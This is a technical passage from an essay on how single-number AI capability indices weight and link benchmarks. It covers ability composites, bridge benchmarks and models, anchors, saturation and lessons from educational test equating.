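with the largest $\lambda$. $A$ is the table of loadings, with one row per benchmark, and $\Sigma$ holds the variances of the abilities and the covariances between them. Fang gives the version for uncorrelated abilities, where $\Sigma$ drops out, along with the change of variables that puts it back. The documentation of ROAR, a suite of reading tests from Stanford University, describes the same thing in words. Citing work by Margaret Wang from 1986 and Mark Reckase's 2009 textbook, it explains that a one-ability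 fit projects the abilities onto a weighted composite whose weights essentially maximise the variance explained.

For the four benchmarks, the equation becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2.4 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} v_k \\ v_a \end{pmatrix} = \lambda \begin{pmatrix} v_k \\ v_a \end{pmatrix}$$

The larger solution is $\lambda = 2 + \sqrt{2.92} \approx 3.71$. The first row then gives $v_a/v_k = 0.71/2.4 \approx 0.30$. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.77 for knowledge and 0.23 for agentic skill. With one knowledge benchmark and three agentic ones, the weights are about 0.23 for knowledge and 0.77 for agentic skill.

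Now compare two models. P is the better agent and Q has more knowledge.

| Model | $k$ | $a$ | Three knowledge benchmarks, one agentic | One knowledge benchmark, three agentic | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 1.46 | 2.54 | 2.00 |
| Q | 2.5 | 1 | 2.16 | 1.34 | 1.75 |

Q leads on the first mix and P on the second, although neither model has changed. These profiles are extreme: with a correlation of 0.8, the difference between a model's two abilities has a standard deviation of 0.63, so P's gap of 2 is more than three standard deviations. If the abilities are normally distributed, the two mixes rank a random pair of models in opposite orders about 11% of the time. The chance is higher for models that are close together, which are usually the ones people want to rank.

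### What moves the weights

The weights are sensitive to the correlation between the abilities, and they change in an unfortunate direction. Here they are for the same three knowledge benchmarks and one agentic benchmark at different correlations.

| Correlation of $k$ and $a$ | Weight on knowledge | Weight on agentic skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
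| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

An ability that only a few benchmarks test has less effect on the single number the less it correlates with the other abilities. At a correlation of zero, the agentic benchmark has no effect on the best single number, because a number that perfectly tracks the three knowledge columns explains more of the table than any compromise between the knowledge and agentic scores.

The weights also depend on the square of each benchmark's steepness. If the agentic benchmark has a loading of 2 instead of 1 and the correlation is 0.8, the weights become 0.42 for knowledge and 0.58 for agentic ability, so one steep agentic benchmark outweighs three knowledge benchmarks. Epoch AI describes its index as giving more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal. That is sensible if there is only one ability to measure, but with two, a benchmark that separates models sharply also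 pulls the scale towards whatever it measures.

The quality of the fit reveals little about what the single number measures. In the original example, the reference composite accounts for 93% of the variance in the four columns, equal weights for 90%, and knowledge alone for 91%. These percentages give no strong reason to prefer one of the three scales, yet P leads on the equally weighted one and Q on the other two. The R² of 0.81 that Ho and colleagues found on well-covered benchmarks is thus evidence that some single number fits, but much weaker evidence about which one.

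The formula is only an approximation for an index fitted to benchmark averages, because it assumes a complete table and measures errors in logits. The Epoch index fits an S-shaped curve to the scores themselves, and most cells of its table are empty. A benchmark with a hundred scores therefore has more influence on the index than one with ten, and a benchmark on which nearly every model scores close to 0% or 100% has almost none. The weights of 0.77 and 0.23 apply only to the toy example, but the real index should also give more weight to the abilities that account for most of the scores, since any method that minimises total misfit does so.

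By a rough count, about ten of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list involve long tasks with many steps, such as operating a computer or fixing software. That is close to the one in four in the example. The other benchmarks are not purely tests of knowledge, though, and the agentic ones surely draw on knowledge too. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

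### Splitting a benchmark

If the weights depend on how many columns an ability fills, they also depend on what counts as a column. With one knowledge benchmark and one agentic benchmark, the weights are equal and P leads Q by 2.00 to 1.75. Splitting the knowledge benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty and entering them separately changes the weights to 0.68 for knowledge and 0.32 for agentic ability. P's score then falls to 1.63 and Q's rises to 2.03, which reverses their order even though every model's answers are the same.

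Ho and colleagues concede this weakness and suggest collecting answers to individual questions and fitting the model to those. Splitting a benchmark would then have no effect, since the questions are the same however they are grouped. But the number of questions would then matter in the way the number of benchmarks does now.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses safety benchmarks that show how large that effect could be. After cleaning, OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, has 1,318 questions, while a benchmark on health-related requests has 200. If the questions had similar loadings, OR-Bench-Hard would count more than six times as much as the health benchmark in a pooled fit. Its designers may have had good reasons for writing that many questions, but they were not deciding how much over-refusal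 should count in someone else's index.

Deliberate splitting is probably rare, and near-duplicates are a more common problem. Five of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues study test whether models refuse harmful requests, and only one tests truthfulness. They point out that an unweighted average gives extra weight to behaviour that several similar benchmarks measure. The same happens in capability indices whenever researchers imitate a popular type of test.

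### Different tests, different composites

So far, both models have been scored on every benchmark. Real tables are rarely that complete, and when scores are missing, two models on the same scale may be scored on different composites.

In the earlier example, the scale has three knowledge benchmarks and one agentic benchmark. If their slopes and difficulties are already fixed, a model's score is the value of $C$ that best matches the results available for it. P scores 1.46 on all four benchmarks, about 1.0 on the three knowledge benchmarks alone, and about 3.3 on the agentic benchmark alone. For Q, the knowledge-only and agentic-only scores are 2.4 and 1.1. All of these scores are on the same scale, and the example contains no noise.

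Epoch AI computes a model's score from the benchmarks it has been evaluated on. The entry rule requires a minimum number of benchmarks but doesn't specify which fields they come from. If models have only one ability, this freedom doesn't bias the scores as long as nobody picks results for being lucky. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering scores, and it counters this with its own test runs and with independent leaderboards that report every outcome. If models have several abilities, however, the choice of benchmarks can bias the scores even when every reported result is honest and typical. A company that builds agents will naturally report results on agentic benchmarks, so its models' scores will depend more on agentic ability than its rivals' scores do.

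The mix of abilities that the number measures can also change along the scale. *Unidimensional Vertical Scaling in Multidimensional Space* (Carlson, 2017) considers test questions that lie along a curve in a space of several abilities and can still be scaled on one dimension. An AI scale would have that shape if easy benchmarks mostly tested knowledge and hard ones mostly tested agentic skill. A ten-point gain would then be mainly in knowledge near the bottom of the scale and mainly in agentic skill near the top. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. On a curve, the two rises could be equally large but reflect gains in different abilities. Missing scores in the table are a separate source of error, because they can shift whole groups of models relative to one another.

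### When benchmarks pull in opposite directions

Capability benchmarks mostly correlate positively, so even a badly weighted composite of them is still a composite of good things. Safety benchmarks lack this general positive correlation, so a badly weighted composite of them may not be.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 language models and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The average correlation among the three benchmarks is −0.18.

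Averaging the three scores largely cancels what they have in common, because two rise with strictness and the third falls. To see how much the average still measures, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to reproduce its ranking of models from 25 well-chosen questions, and the rank correlation with the full average was 0.79. They then reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard so that all three scores rise with strictness, keeping the same questions and model answers. The average correlation among the benchmarks became 0.78, and the short test's rank correlation with the full average rose to 0.96.

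Unlike an average, a one-ability fit can reverse a benchmark's direction by itself if it is allowed to give that benchmark a negative slope. In a one-ability fit to all the individual questions, the typical loadings were 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. The benchmarks then no longer cancel, but the resulting scale measures strictness. A model that refused everything would score near the top, and a model that learned to answer more harmless questions would lose points. The number of benchmarks of each kind has determined how the scale trades helpfulness against caution. As Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write, any combined score encodes a substantive choice about how to value these outcomes.

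### The case for the number

The single number is more than an artifact of the table, because it also predicts results outside it. The best evidence is that the scores of Ho and colleagues predict METR's time horizons better than a typical single benchmark does, with an R² of 0.85 against a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. Ho and colleagues fitted the line on about 60% of the models, chosen at random, and checked its predictions on the rest.

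Six single benchmarks predicted better than the pooled score, including FrontierMath, with an R² of 0.97. But each of those six results is based on at most 13 models, about half as many as the pooled score's, and a high R² is easier to get with so few. The science benchmark GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75. Most surprisingly, SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning that its predictions were worse than guessing the average, even though its tasks resemble METR's software tasks more than most benchmarks' tasks do. Small samples may well explain that too. The pooled score covers more models over a wider range and averages out the quirks of individual tests, which seems to matter more for rough prediction than testing the right subject.

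On the fitted line, one doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 0.19 units on the original scale, or about 4.5 points on the public index. Epoch AI's rule of thumb when the index launched was five points per doubling.

Still, a high R² cannot show that the weights are right. In the toy example, the knowledge-heavy composite explains 77% of the variance in agentic skill, compared with 64% for knowledge alone. If the correlation between the abilities rises to 0.93, the value calculated earlier for a pool covering five years of releases, the same mix of benchmarks explains 92%. A scale can therefore be weighted heavily towards knowledge and still predict agentic performance very well across a pool of old and new models. The time-horizon result justifies using the index to estimate roughly what a model can do, but it does not rule out a bias that would reverse the ranking of two closely matched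 models.

### Bias relative to what?

The bias in P's score of 1.46 depends on what the user wants the scale to measure. If the user wants equal weights, P's value on the target composite is 2.00 and the linking bias is −0.54. If the user cares only about agentic skill, the target value is 3 and the bias is −1.54. If the user wants a measure that is about three quarters knowledge, the score needs no correction. The tilt is the same in all three cases because it is a property of the data and the fit. A claim that an index is biased is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the target.

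Educational testers face this choice when they combine subtests. ROAR's documentation lists several grounds for choosing weights: the importance of each skill, the reliability of the total, or its correlation with some outside measure. These can lead to different weights, and which is best depends on the use. For its own composite of letter, word and phoneme tests, ROAR compared several candidates on stated criteria: reliability, prediction of other outcomes, and accuracy in classifying pupils. It chose a one-ability model because that came out best, so a one-ability fit can be a good choice when it is tested against alternatives. ROAR then added a sentence-reading test using weights from a principal component analysis, and it does not re-estimate those weights each time it scores pupils.

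The Epoch index has no published target composite of this kind. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and these criteria influence the weights but don't determine them. Ho and colleagues note that users can apply the method to their own selection of benchmarks or give some benchmarks more weight. Another approach is to estimate several abilities first and then project them onto one scale. *A General Approach for Estimating Projective IRT Models* (Chalmers, Falk and Reise, 2026) extends this approach to a wider range of IRT models.

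Epoch AI could reply that the target is general capability, which can be defined without a list of weights. This is reasonable if a common ability lies behind the scores. If $k$ and $a$ correlate at 0.8 only because both depend equally on such an ability, an equally weighted composite correlates with it at 0.94, and the knowledge-heavy one at 0.93. The tilt therefore barely affects how well the composite measures the common ability across a whole pool of models. The reply is weaker if abilities rise together mainly because developers work on all of them, as in Burnham's "contingent" world, since there is then no underlying quantity for the weights to approximate. Even if there is a common ability, P and Q change places when the mix changes.

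### Is it like an IQ test?

Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test because both aim to measure a broad capability that is useful across many tasks. The comparison is fair in some respects, since IQ tests also contain distinct kinds of task, and scores on them share one dominant factor. Psychologists use the total score because it predicts outcomes outside the test, and the time-horizon result is similar evidence for the index.

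But everyone who takes a given IQ test gets essentially the same subtests, and the publisher decides beforehand how to combine the scores for everyone. The Wechsler tests, for example, convert each core subtest score to a common scale and sum the results. People can dispute whether these weights are sensible, but they can look them up. The weights in an AI index are estimated when the index is fitted to benchmark results, vary with the benchmarks a model took, and may change when new results are added.

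The populations also differ. An IQ score places a person relative to a large sample of people of the same age, while an AI index is based on whatever models companies have released and somebody has tested. The correlations in $\Sigma$ come from that pool. If several developers began to specialise, the correlation between knowledge and agentic skill would fall. In the toy example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the weight on knowledge from 0.77 to 0.82 without any change in the benchmarks. Older models would then get slightly different scores for the same answers.

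An AI index based on a fixed set of benchmarks with published weights would be more like an IQ test, but it would stop working within a few years as the benchmarks saturated. Linked scales were built to solve this problem. IQ tests can keep the same questions for a decade or more because people's abilities change slowly.

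## How does the choice of bridge tilt the scale?

When two groups of models share only a few benchmarks, those benchmarks alone determine how far apart the groups are on the scale. The other scores, however many there are, only affect comparisons within each group. An index can therefore weight knowledge and agentic skill sensibly within each generation of models and still put the generations too close together or too far apart. Bridge models and anchors can cause similar errors.

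The examples below use the same two abilities, knowledge $k$ and agentic skill $a$. All slopes are 1 and there is no noise, so any error comes from the link. The target composite weights both abilities equally. The numbers are illustrative and in raw units, before conversion to index points.

### Bridge benchmarks

Suppose an older group of models averages $(k, a) = (0, 0)$ and a newer group averages $(1, 3)$. Each group has its own benchmarks, which weight the two abilities equally, and both groups took one bridge benchmark. The bridge has weights $w_k$ and $w_a$ that add up to 1. Subtracting the older group's average logit on the bridge from the newer group's cancels the difficulty:

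$$\text{linked distance} = w_k \cdot 1 + w_a \cdot 3$$

| Bridge benchmark | $w_k$ | $w_a$ | Linked distance | Distance on the target | Linking bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz on facts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Even mix | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Computer-use test | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | +1 |

The bias moves every newer model by the same amount relative to every older one, so rankings within a generation stay correct but rankings across generations can reverse. For example, an older model at (1.5, 1.5) has a target value of 1.5, and a newer one at (0.5, 2) has 1.25. With the computer-use test as the bridge, the newer model gets 2.25 and ranks above the older one. The bias affects estimates of progress most, since the same two generations are three times as far apart with one bridge as with another.

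For any two groups, let $\Delta_k$ and $\Delta_a$ be the growth in each ability and $t_a$ the target's weight on agentic skill. Because both sets of weights add up to 1, the bias simplifies to a product:

$$\text{bias} = (w_a - t_a)(\Delta_a - \Delta_k)$$

The bias is zero if either factor is zero. If both abilities had grown by 2, every bridge in the table, including the quiz, would give a distance of 2. If the bridge has the target's mix, the abilities can grow at any rates without causing bias.

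This may explain why some testers find that a bridge's content matters little. In *Evaluating Common Item Block Options when Faced with Practical Constraints*, Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker used data from several professional credentialing exams. Their results suggest that the shared questions need not match the whole exam's proportions of content or difficulty if the exam measures a single ability. Such an exam has no second ability that could grow at a different rate.

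Bridges between distant generations of AI models probably lean towards knowledge more often than towards agentic skill. OSWorld is the oldest of the four agentic benchmarks with the largest weights in Burnham's second component, and Ho and colleagues date it to April 2024, a year after GPT-4. Models of GPT-4's generation probably have few scores on such tests, and most of those would be near zero. If agentic skill has grown faster than knowledge since then, links through older question-and-answer tests understate progress relative to a target that weights the two equally. This is an inference, and coding benchmarks may supply part of the link.

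Even if both abilities grow equally over the whole period, the choice of bridge can bias a scale that links generations step by step. Suppose the average model's knowledge and agentic abilities move from (0, 0) to (3, 1) and then to (4, 4). Each ability has grown by 4, so any bridge that directly links the first and last generations gives a distance of 4. But a knowledge bridge for the first step and an agentic bridge for the second give 3 + 3 = 6, and the opposite choice gives 1 + 1 = 2. The overestimate could arise if the popular benchmarks of each period test whatever developers are improving fastest.

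Wiberg (2025) compared linking plans for educational tests in *Equating Test Scores with Different Linkage Plans Using IRT Observed-Score Equating* and found that longer chains did worse. A direct link always had the smallest bias, and the longest chain had the largest errors. AI indices often have no direct link between their oldest and newest models.

### Bridge models

Now suppose the task is to put a knowledge benchmark and an agentic benchmark on one scale, using models that took both. Let the knowledge benchmark define the scale, so that a model's capability $C$ equals its $k$. The agentic benchmark has a true difficulty of $d_A$, and the bridge models' average logit on it is their average $a$ minus $d_A$. The one-ability formula assumes that the same capability produced both sets of scores, so it estimates the difficulty as

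$$D_A = \overline{k} - (\overline{a} - d_A) = d_A + \overline{(k - a)}$$

where the bars mark averages over the bridge models. The error in the difficulty is the bridge models' average $k - a$.

If the bridge models are all agentic specialists with $a - k = 1$, the agentic benchmark appears one unit easier than it is. A balanced model at (2, 2) tested only on the agentic benchmark has a logit of $2 - d_A$, and adding the estimated difficulty of $d_A - 1$ gives a capability of 1. On the knowledge benchmark, the same model would get 2. A specialist at (2, 3) gets 2 on either benchmark, so the error doesn't show up in the bridge models and affects only models with a different profile.

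Calling a model balanced at (2, 2) assumes that a knowledge score of 2 is as good as an agentic score of 2, but the two abilities have no natural common unit. Here, zero on each ability is the older group's average. A model is a specialist only relative to some reference group. If every developer turned to agentic work, a model that now counts as an agentic specialist would become average. A target composite therefore needs a reference group as well as weights.

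The same reasoning applies to benchmarks that mix abilities. If two benchmarks weight knowledge differently, the error is the difference in weights times the bridge models' average $k - a$. *The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions* (Dorans, Lin and colleagues, 2014) derived equations for linking tests of several abilities and compared them with an earlier simulation. The simulation had three groups of test-takers, whose average abilities in two content areas were (0, 0), (0.15, 0.25) and (0.30, 0.30). Every test had 80 questions, and each group took both tests being linked.

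In one comparison, four fifths of one test's questions came from the first area, and four fifths of the other's came from the second. The two balanced groups gave nearly the same link, even though one was clearly stronger than the other. The third group, which was relatively better in the second area, made the second test look easier. The formula gives this shift as (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.15 − 0.25), or −0.06 logits per question. When both tests had the same content mix, all three groups gave nearly the same link, whether the two abilities correlated at 0.95 or only at 0.50. Tests that measure several abilities can therefore still link well, as long as they measure them in the same proportions.

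Educational testers call people who connect two tests in this way common persons. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses AI models in this role to put separate sets of questions on one scale. It argues that the method especially suits AI because researchers can run the same models on every question, which is rarely feasible with people. This provides enough bridges, but they may still have similar profiles.

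Common persons also let us check whether one ability is enough. Masters (1985) pointed out this advantage in *Common-person equating with the Rasch model*, after linking 14 forms of a reading test that had no questions in common. For AI models, we can plot each bridge model's logit on one benchmark against its logit on the other. With one ability and equal slopes, the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, apart from noise. But specialists that all have $a - k = 1$ also lie on such a line. Their shared advantage shifts the line by one unit, just as a one-unit difference in difficulty would. The check therefore works only if the bridge models differ in $a - k$.

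*Deepening Understanding of Common Persons Design in Score Equating* reports a somewhat reassuring simulation in which the characteristics of the common persons had little effect on accuracy. The formula predicts this when both tests measure the same ability, because $k - a$ then drops out. But for a quiz and a computer-use test, it predicts that the bridge models' profiles determine the result.

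Ho and colleagues excluded systems that developers had heavily optimised for a single benchmark, such as the many agent set-ups built for SWE-bench Verified, partly because these could get unrepresentative capability scores. This helps by removing extreme specialists, but it does not correct for a developer's models being generally stronger in some capabilities than in others.

### Anchor models

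Anchors can change the size of every gap on the scale. Suppose two anchor models are 2 raw units apart on one set of benchmarks and 4 apart on another, and the index sets the gap to 20 points in both cases. One raw unit then equals 10 points on the first set and 5 on the second. A newer model that is 3 raw units above the upper anchor on both sets would score 30 points above that anchor using the first set and 15 using the second.

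Within one index, this only changes the units and leaves the order of models unchanged. Problems arise when people compare two indices with the same anchors, or two versions of one index that use different benchmarks.

Anchors with different profiles are closer together on some benchmarks than on others. If the lower anchor is at (0, 2) and the upper one is at (4, 4), they differ by 4 in knowledge and by 2 in agentic skill. The last column below is for a model that beats the upper anchor by 3 raw units in each ability.

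| Weight on agentic skill | Raw gap between anchors | Points per raw unit | New model's lead over the upper anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 17 points |
| 0.50 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 20 points |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 24 points |

The Epoch index's anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, may be of this kind. In Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is near the agentic end of the second component and GPT-5 is near the opposite end.

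That pattern suggests that if GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is smaller in agentic work than elsewhere, adding agentic benchmarks to the index would shrink the raw gap between the anchors. Because the anchors would stay at 130 and 150, each raw unit would then be worth more points. Models above GPT-5 would rise and models below Claude 3.5 Sonnet would fall, even if none of them had changed relative to the anchors.

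The effect is probably smaller than in the table, because GPT-5 is also far ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in general capability. The evidence for the opposite profiles is also weak. The second component was only borderline significant, and Burnham used each model's best score across reasoning settings, whereas the index uses GPT-5 at its medium setting as the anchor.

When the index launched, Epoch AI told a reader that it roughly planned to keep these two values as new benchmarks came in. Its *FAQ* leaves open that they may change. Keeping them makes the numbers look stable, but it does not keep the unit constant if the mix of benchmarks shifts. Ho and colleagues tried several benchmarks as anchors and found that the estimates hardly moved. That is reassuring about their fitting procedure, but it does not test for this effect because they did not change the mix of benchmarks.

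### Why a good fit does not reveal the bias

In the first example, the distance is 1 when a quiz is the only bridge and 3 when the computer-use test is. Both fits reproduce every bridge score perfectly, so nothing in them indicates that the other bridge would have given a different answer.

Using both bridges shows that they disagree, but not which one to trust. The newer group gained 1 on the quiz and 3 on the computer-use test, and two different explanations predict these same scores. Capability may have risen by 1, with the computer-use test 2 units easier for newer models than for older models of the same capability. Or capability may have risen by 3, with the quiz 2 units harder for newer models.

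A question shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group than for another at the same level of ability. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026) works through an example in which the analyst wrongly assumes that one question is equally hard for both groups and uses it as the anchor. This mistake doesn't change the predicted answers, but it attributes part of the difference between the groups to ability instead of to the questions, or the other way round.

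To choose between such accounts, an analyst needs an assumption from outside the data. A common one is sparsity, which means that all but a few questions work the same way in both groups. With four quizzes and one computer-use test as bridges, this assumption makes the computer-use test the exception and puts the distance at 1. With one quiz and four computer-use tests, it puts the distance at 3. The result therefore depends on how many benchmarks of each kind happen to exist.

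### How a joint fit averages the bridges

A real table has many bridges, and a joint fit gives roughly a weighted average of the distances they imply. The weights depend on how much information each score carries about capability. Under the noise assumption that Epoch AI now uses, this is approximately

$$I = \frac{\alpha_b^2\,\mu(1-\mu)}{4\sigma_b^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the expected score, $\alpha_b$ the benchmark's slope and $\sigma_b$ its typical error at an expected score of 50%. The formula is the square of the curve's steepness, $\alpha_b\mu(1-\mu)$, divided by the variance of the noise, $4\sigma_b^2\mu(1-\mu)$. The original least-squares fit in effect assumed constant noise, which makes extreme scores count for even less.

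| Expected score | Weight with constant noise | Weight with noise that shrinks near 0% and 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.002 | 0.04 |

A score of 5% gets the same weight as a score of 95%. To link two groups, a benchmark has to be informative about both. If the two groups' scores carry information $I_1$ and $I_2$, its weight as a bridge is $I_1I_2/(I_1+I_2)$, which cannot exceed the smaller of $I_1$ and $I_2$.

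Saturation can therefore tilt a scale without any change in the models. Return to the groups at (0, 0) and (1, 3), now with four knowledge bridges and one agentic bridge. All have the same slope and typical error. On the agentic bridge, the groups score 18% and 82%. The distance depends on how hard the knowledge bridges are:

| Older group's score on the knowledge bridges | Newer group's score | Linked distance |
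|---|---|---|
| 38% | 62% | 1.27 |
| 87% | 95% | 1.72 |
| 97% | 99% | 2.44 |

Every row has four knowledge bridges and one agentic bridge, and the groups' abilities never change. But as the knowledge bridges become too easy, they lose influence, and the agentic bridge pulls the distance towards 3. The scale therefore gives more weight to whichever ability has the less saturated benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes results on harder benchmarks as more informative about general capability. This is right for strong models in that easy benchmarks no longer separate them. But a benchmark so hard that older models all score near zero is almost useless for linking them to newer ones. Ho and colleagues also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most available scores fall on the flat part of the curve. The first models to do well on such a benchmark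 may look stronger than they are until more results come in.

### More bridges of the same kind

Random error in a link shrinks as the data grow, but linking bias does not. Kolen and Brennan (2004), in *Standard Errors of Equating*, note that random error becomes negligible in large samples and would vanish if the whole population took the tests.

Suppose each knowledge bridge gives a distance of 1 with a random error of 0.5. The average of four such bridges has a 90% interval from 0.59 to 1.41, and the average of a hundred has an interval from 0.92 to 1.08. The distance on the target is 2, so adding bridges only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

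Two knowledge bridges and two agentic ones average 2, which is correct, but their values differ widely. An interval based on their spread runs from about 1.1 to 2.9, more than twice as wide as the one from four knowledge bridges. A one-ability fit looks most precise when all its bridges are wrong in the same direction, so a reader who prefers narrower error bars would choose the worse scale.

Standard errors in educational testing share this weakness. According to *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), they usually treat the tests and questions as fixed and account only for the random sampling of test-takers. The intervals on the Epoch index likewise assume that the one-ability formula holds for the benchmarks in the table, and they do not cover how the results would differ with another selection of benchmarks. A better check is to refit the index without each family of similar benchmarks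 in turn and see how far the scores move. Dropping one benchmark at a time is a weaker test, because the others in its family keep the scale where it was.

Another remedy is to give similar benchmarks less weight. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) compare written descriptions of the benchmarks to find similar ones. They then divide each benchmark's weight by its number of close neighbours, including itself and counting partial similarity as a fraction. Four identical copies with no other neighbours therefore count as one benchmark. They tested this on developer-reported scores for 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations. Adding complete copies of existing benchmarks moved models by an average of 0.63 places in the ranking with these weights, compared with 1.95 places when every entry counted equally.

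Their method can weight skills unevenly when models have scores on different benchmarks. Suppose two near-identical quizzes each get a weight of one half and a computer-use test gets a weight of 1. A model with all three scores has equal weight on knowledge and agentic skill, but if one quiz score is missing, only a third of the model's weight is on knowledge. Lin and Lin solve this by computing each model's weights from the benchmarks it has scores on.

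Their weighting hardly changed how well the scale predicted rankings on held-out benchmarks. The difference from equal weights was about 0.002 in rank correlation, too small to distinguish from zero. Predictive accuracy therefore gives little guidance on which weights to choose. Benchmark descriptions are also only a rough guide to which benchmarks test similar abilities, since a law quiz and a chemistry quiz may both mainly measure how much a model has memorised.

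### Choosing bridges

Bridge benchmarks should have the same mix of abilities as the target composite. Moses gives an equivalent rule for educational tests: the quality of a link depends on how well the shared questions represent both tests. If the target weights its abilities equally, two quizzes and two computer-use tests are better than ten quizzes. The mix must still match after the fit weights scores by their information, so a saturated quiz does not count as a full knowledge bridge. If one ability has no informative bridge, testing older models on an easy agentic benchmark will help more than adding another quiz.

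Linking a new generation to several older ones also helps. Moses reports that from 1994 to 2016, each new form of the SAT, the American college admissions test, had links to four old forms. With several links, testers can see that something is wrong when one disagrees with the others, and no single bad link determines the result. For an AI index, the extra links are most useful if they use different kinds of benchmarks.

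Some pairs of tests may be too different to put on one scale. Moses cites a rule that testers should align the scores of two tests only if the scores correlate at 0.866 or more, because at that level knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other. Epoch AI's median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73, which would reduce the uncertainty by only about a third. The comparison is rough, because an index pools many benchmarks instead of converting one into another, but it is still a reason to distrust links that depend on a single pair of benchmarks.

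The number of bridge models matters too. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined a link between two versions of METR's time horizons, based on seven bridge models, and a link between MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, based on six. With so few bridge models, each link had a good chance of detecting a difference in slope only if the difference was about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 bridge models with the same noise and spread of scores, and possibly fewer if they covered the range of scores better. Costa recommends choosing bridge models deliberately, across the whole range of scores and from different model families.

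Choosing bridges from different families matters because models from one developer tend to have similar profiles. If the five Claude models at the top of Burnham's second component were the bridges, for example, their values of $k - a$ would be much the same and would not average out.

A good set of bridge models includes generalists as well as specialists of opposite kinds. If three models have $k - a$ equal to 1, 0 and −1, their estimates of the agentic benchmark's difficulty are one unit too high, correct and one unit too low, and the average is correct. Three generalists would also give the correct difficulty, but their estimates would agree so closely that the two benchmarks would seem to measure the same ability. When specialists are included, the spread of the estimates shows how wrong the link could be for a model with an unusual profile.

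## How large is the bias in educational testing?

Linking bias in exams is usually small. Studies of the GRE and the LSAT, the American admissions tests for graduate and law schools, found that scores barely changed when testers allowed for a second ability. But the bias is small largely because of how testers build the exams and who takes them, and few of those conditions hold for AI benchmarks.

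Most of the evidence concerns equating, which makes scores from different versions of the same exam, called forms, interchangeable. According to *Linking and Equating I CTT Methods* (Kolen, 2025), test developers try to make the forms as similar as possible in content and statistical properties. Equating then only has to correct for the remaining differences in difficulty.

### Two admissions tests

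The verbal part of the GRE had reading comprehension questions and stand-alone verbal questions. *The Effects of Violations of Unidimensionality* (Dorans and Kingston, 1985) compared the links from fitting one ability to all the questions with the links from fitting a separate ability to each kind. *The Consequences of Multidimensionality to IRT Equating Outcomes* (Ricker, 2007), which reviews this and later studies, reports that scores on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.73 to 0.80 on the four test forms, and that the links differed somewhat but were robust to treating the two abilities as one.

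Camilli, Wang and Fesq made the same comparison for six forms of the LSAT in *The Effects of Dimensionality on True Score Conversion Tables* (1992). They found two abilities on every form, apparently inductive and deductive reasoning, but the score conversion tables were very similar whether they fitted the questions together or separately. Ricker's summary of their later article, *The Effects of Dimensionality on Equating the Law School Admission Test* (1995), gives correlations of 0.68 to 0.75 between the two abilities. The differences in scores were small, and were largest at the top and bottom of the scale.

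Both studies compare two ways of fitting the same exam, so they can't measure how far either link is from the truth. In both, assuming a single ability made little difference. We would expect this if every form has the same mix of questions, because a tilt toward one ability then affects all forms alike. Camilli and colleagues suggested that careful test construction might explain their result.

The exam correlations aren't directly comparable to Epoch AI's median of 0.73 between benchmarks, although the numbers are similar. Progress shared across several generations of models raises Epoch's figure, whereas the exam figures come from people who applied to the same kind of school within a few years.

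### One dominant ability

A theoretical argument also supports single-ability scales. Under the strict definition, a long mathematics test has two dimensions if just two of its questions also depend on reading skill. Stout (1989), in *A New Item Response Theory Modeling Approach*, considers this definition impractical because almost every question depends on some minor skill of its own, and he proposes counting only the major abilities.

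A test is essentially unidimensional if, among people with the same value $\theta$ of the dominant ability, the answers to different questions are almost unrelated on average. Let $U_i$ be 1 if a person answers question $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. For a test of $N$ questions, the average

$$D_N(\theta) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\text{cov}(U_i, U_j \mid \theta)\right|$$

must then shrink towards zero as the test gets longer. (Stout's formal definition uses a slightly different average, taken over every sizeable subset of the questions, but he thinks the two are equivalent for realistic tests.) If the condition holds, only one ability fits the answers, apart from changes of scale that keep people in the same order. A suitably weighted total score will also estimate that ability as precisely as anyone likes, given enough questions.

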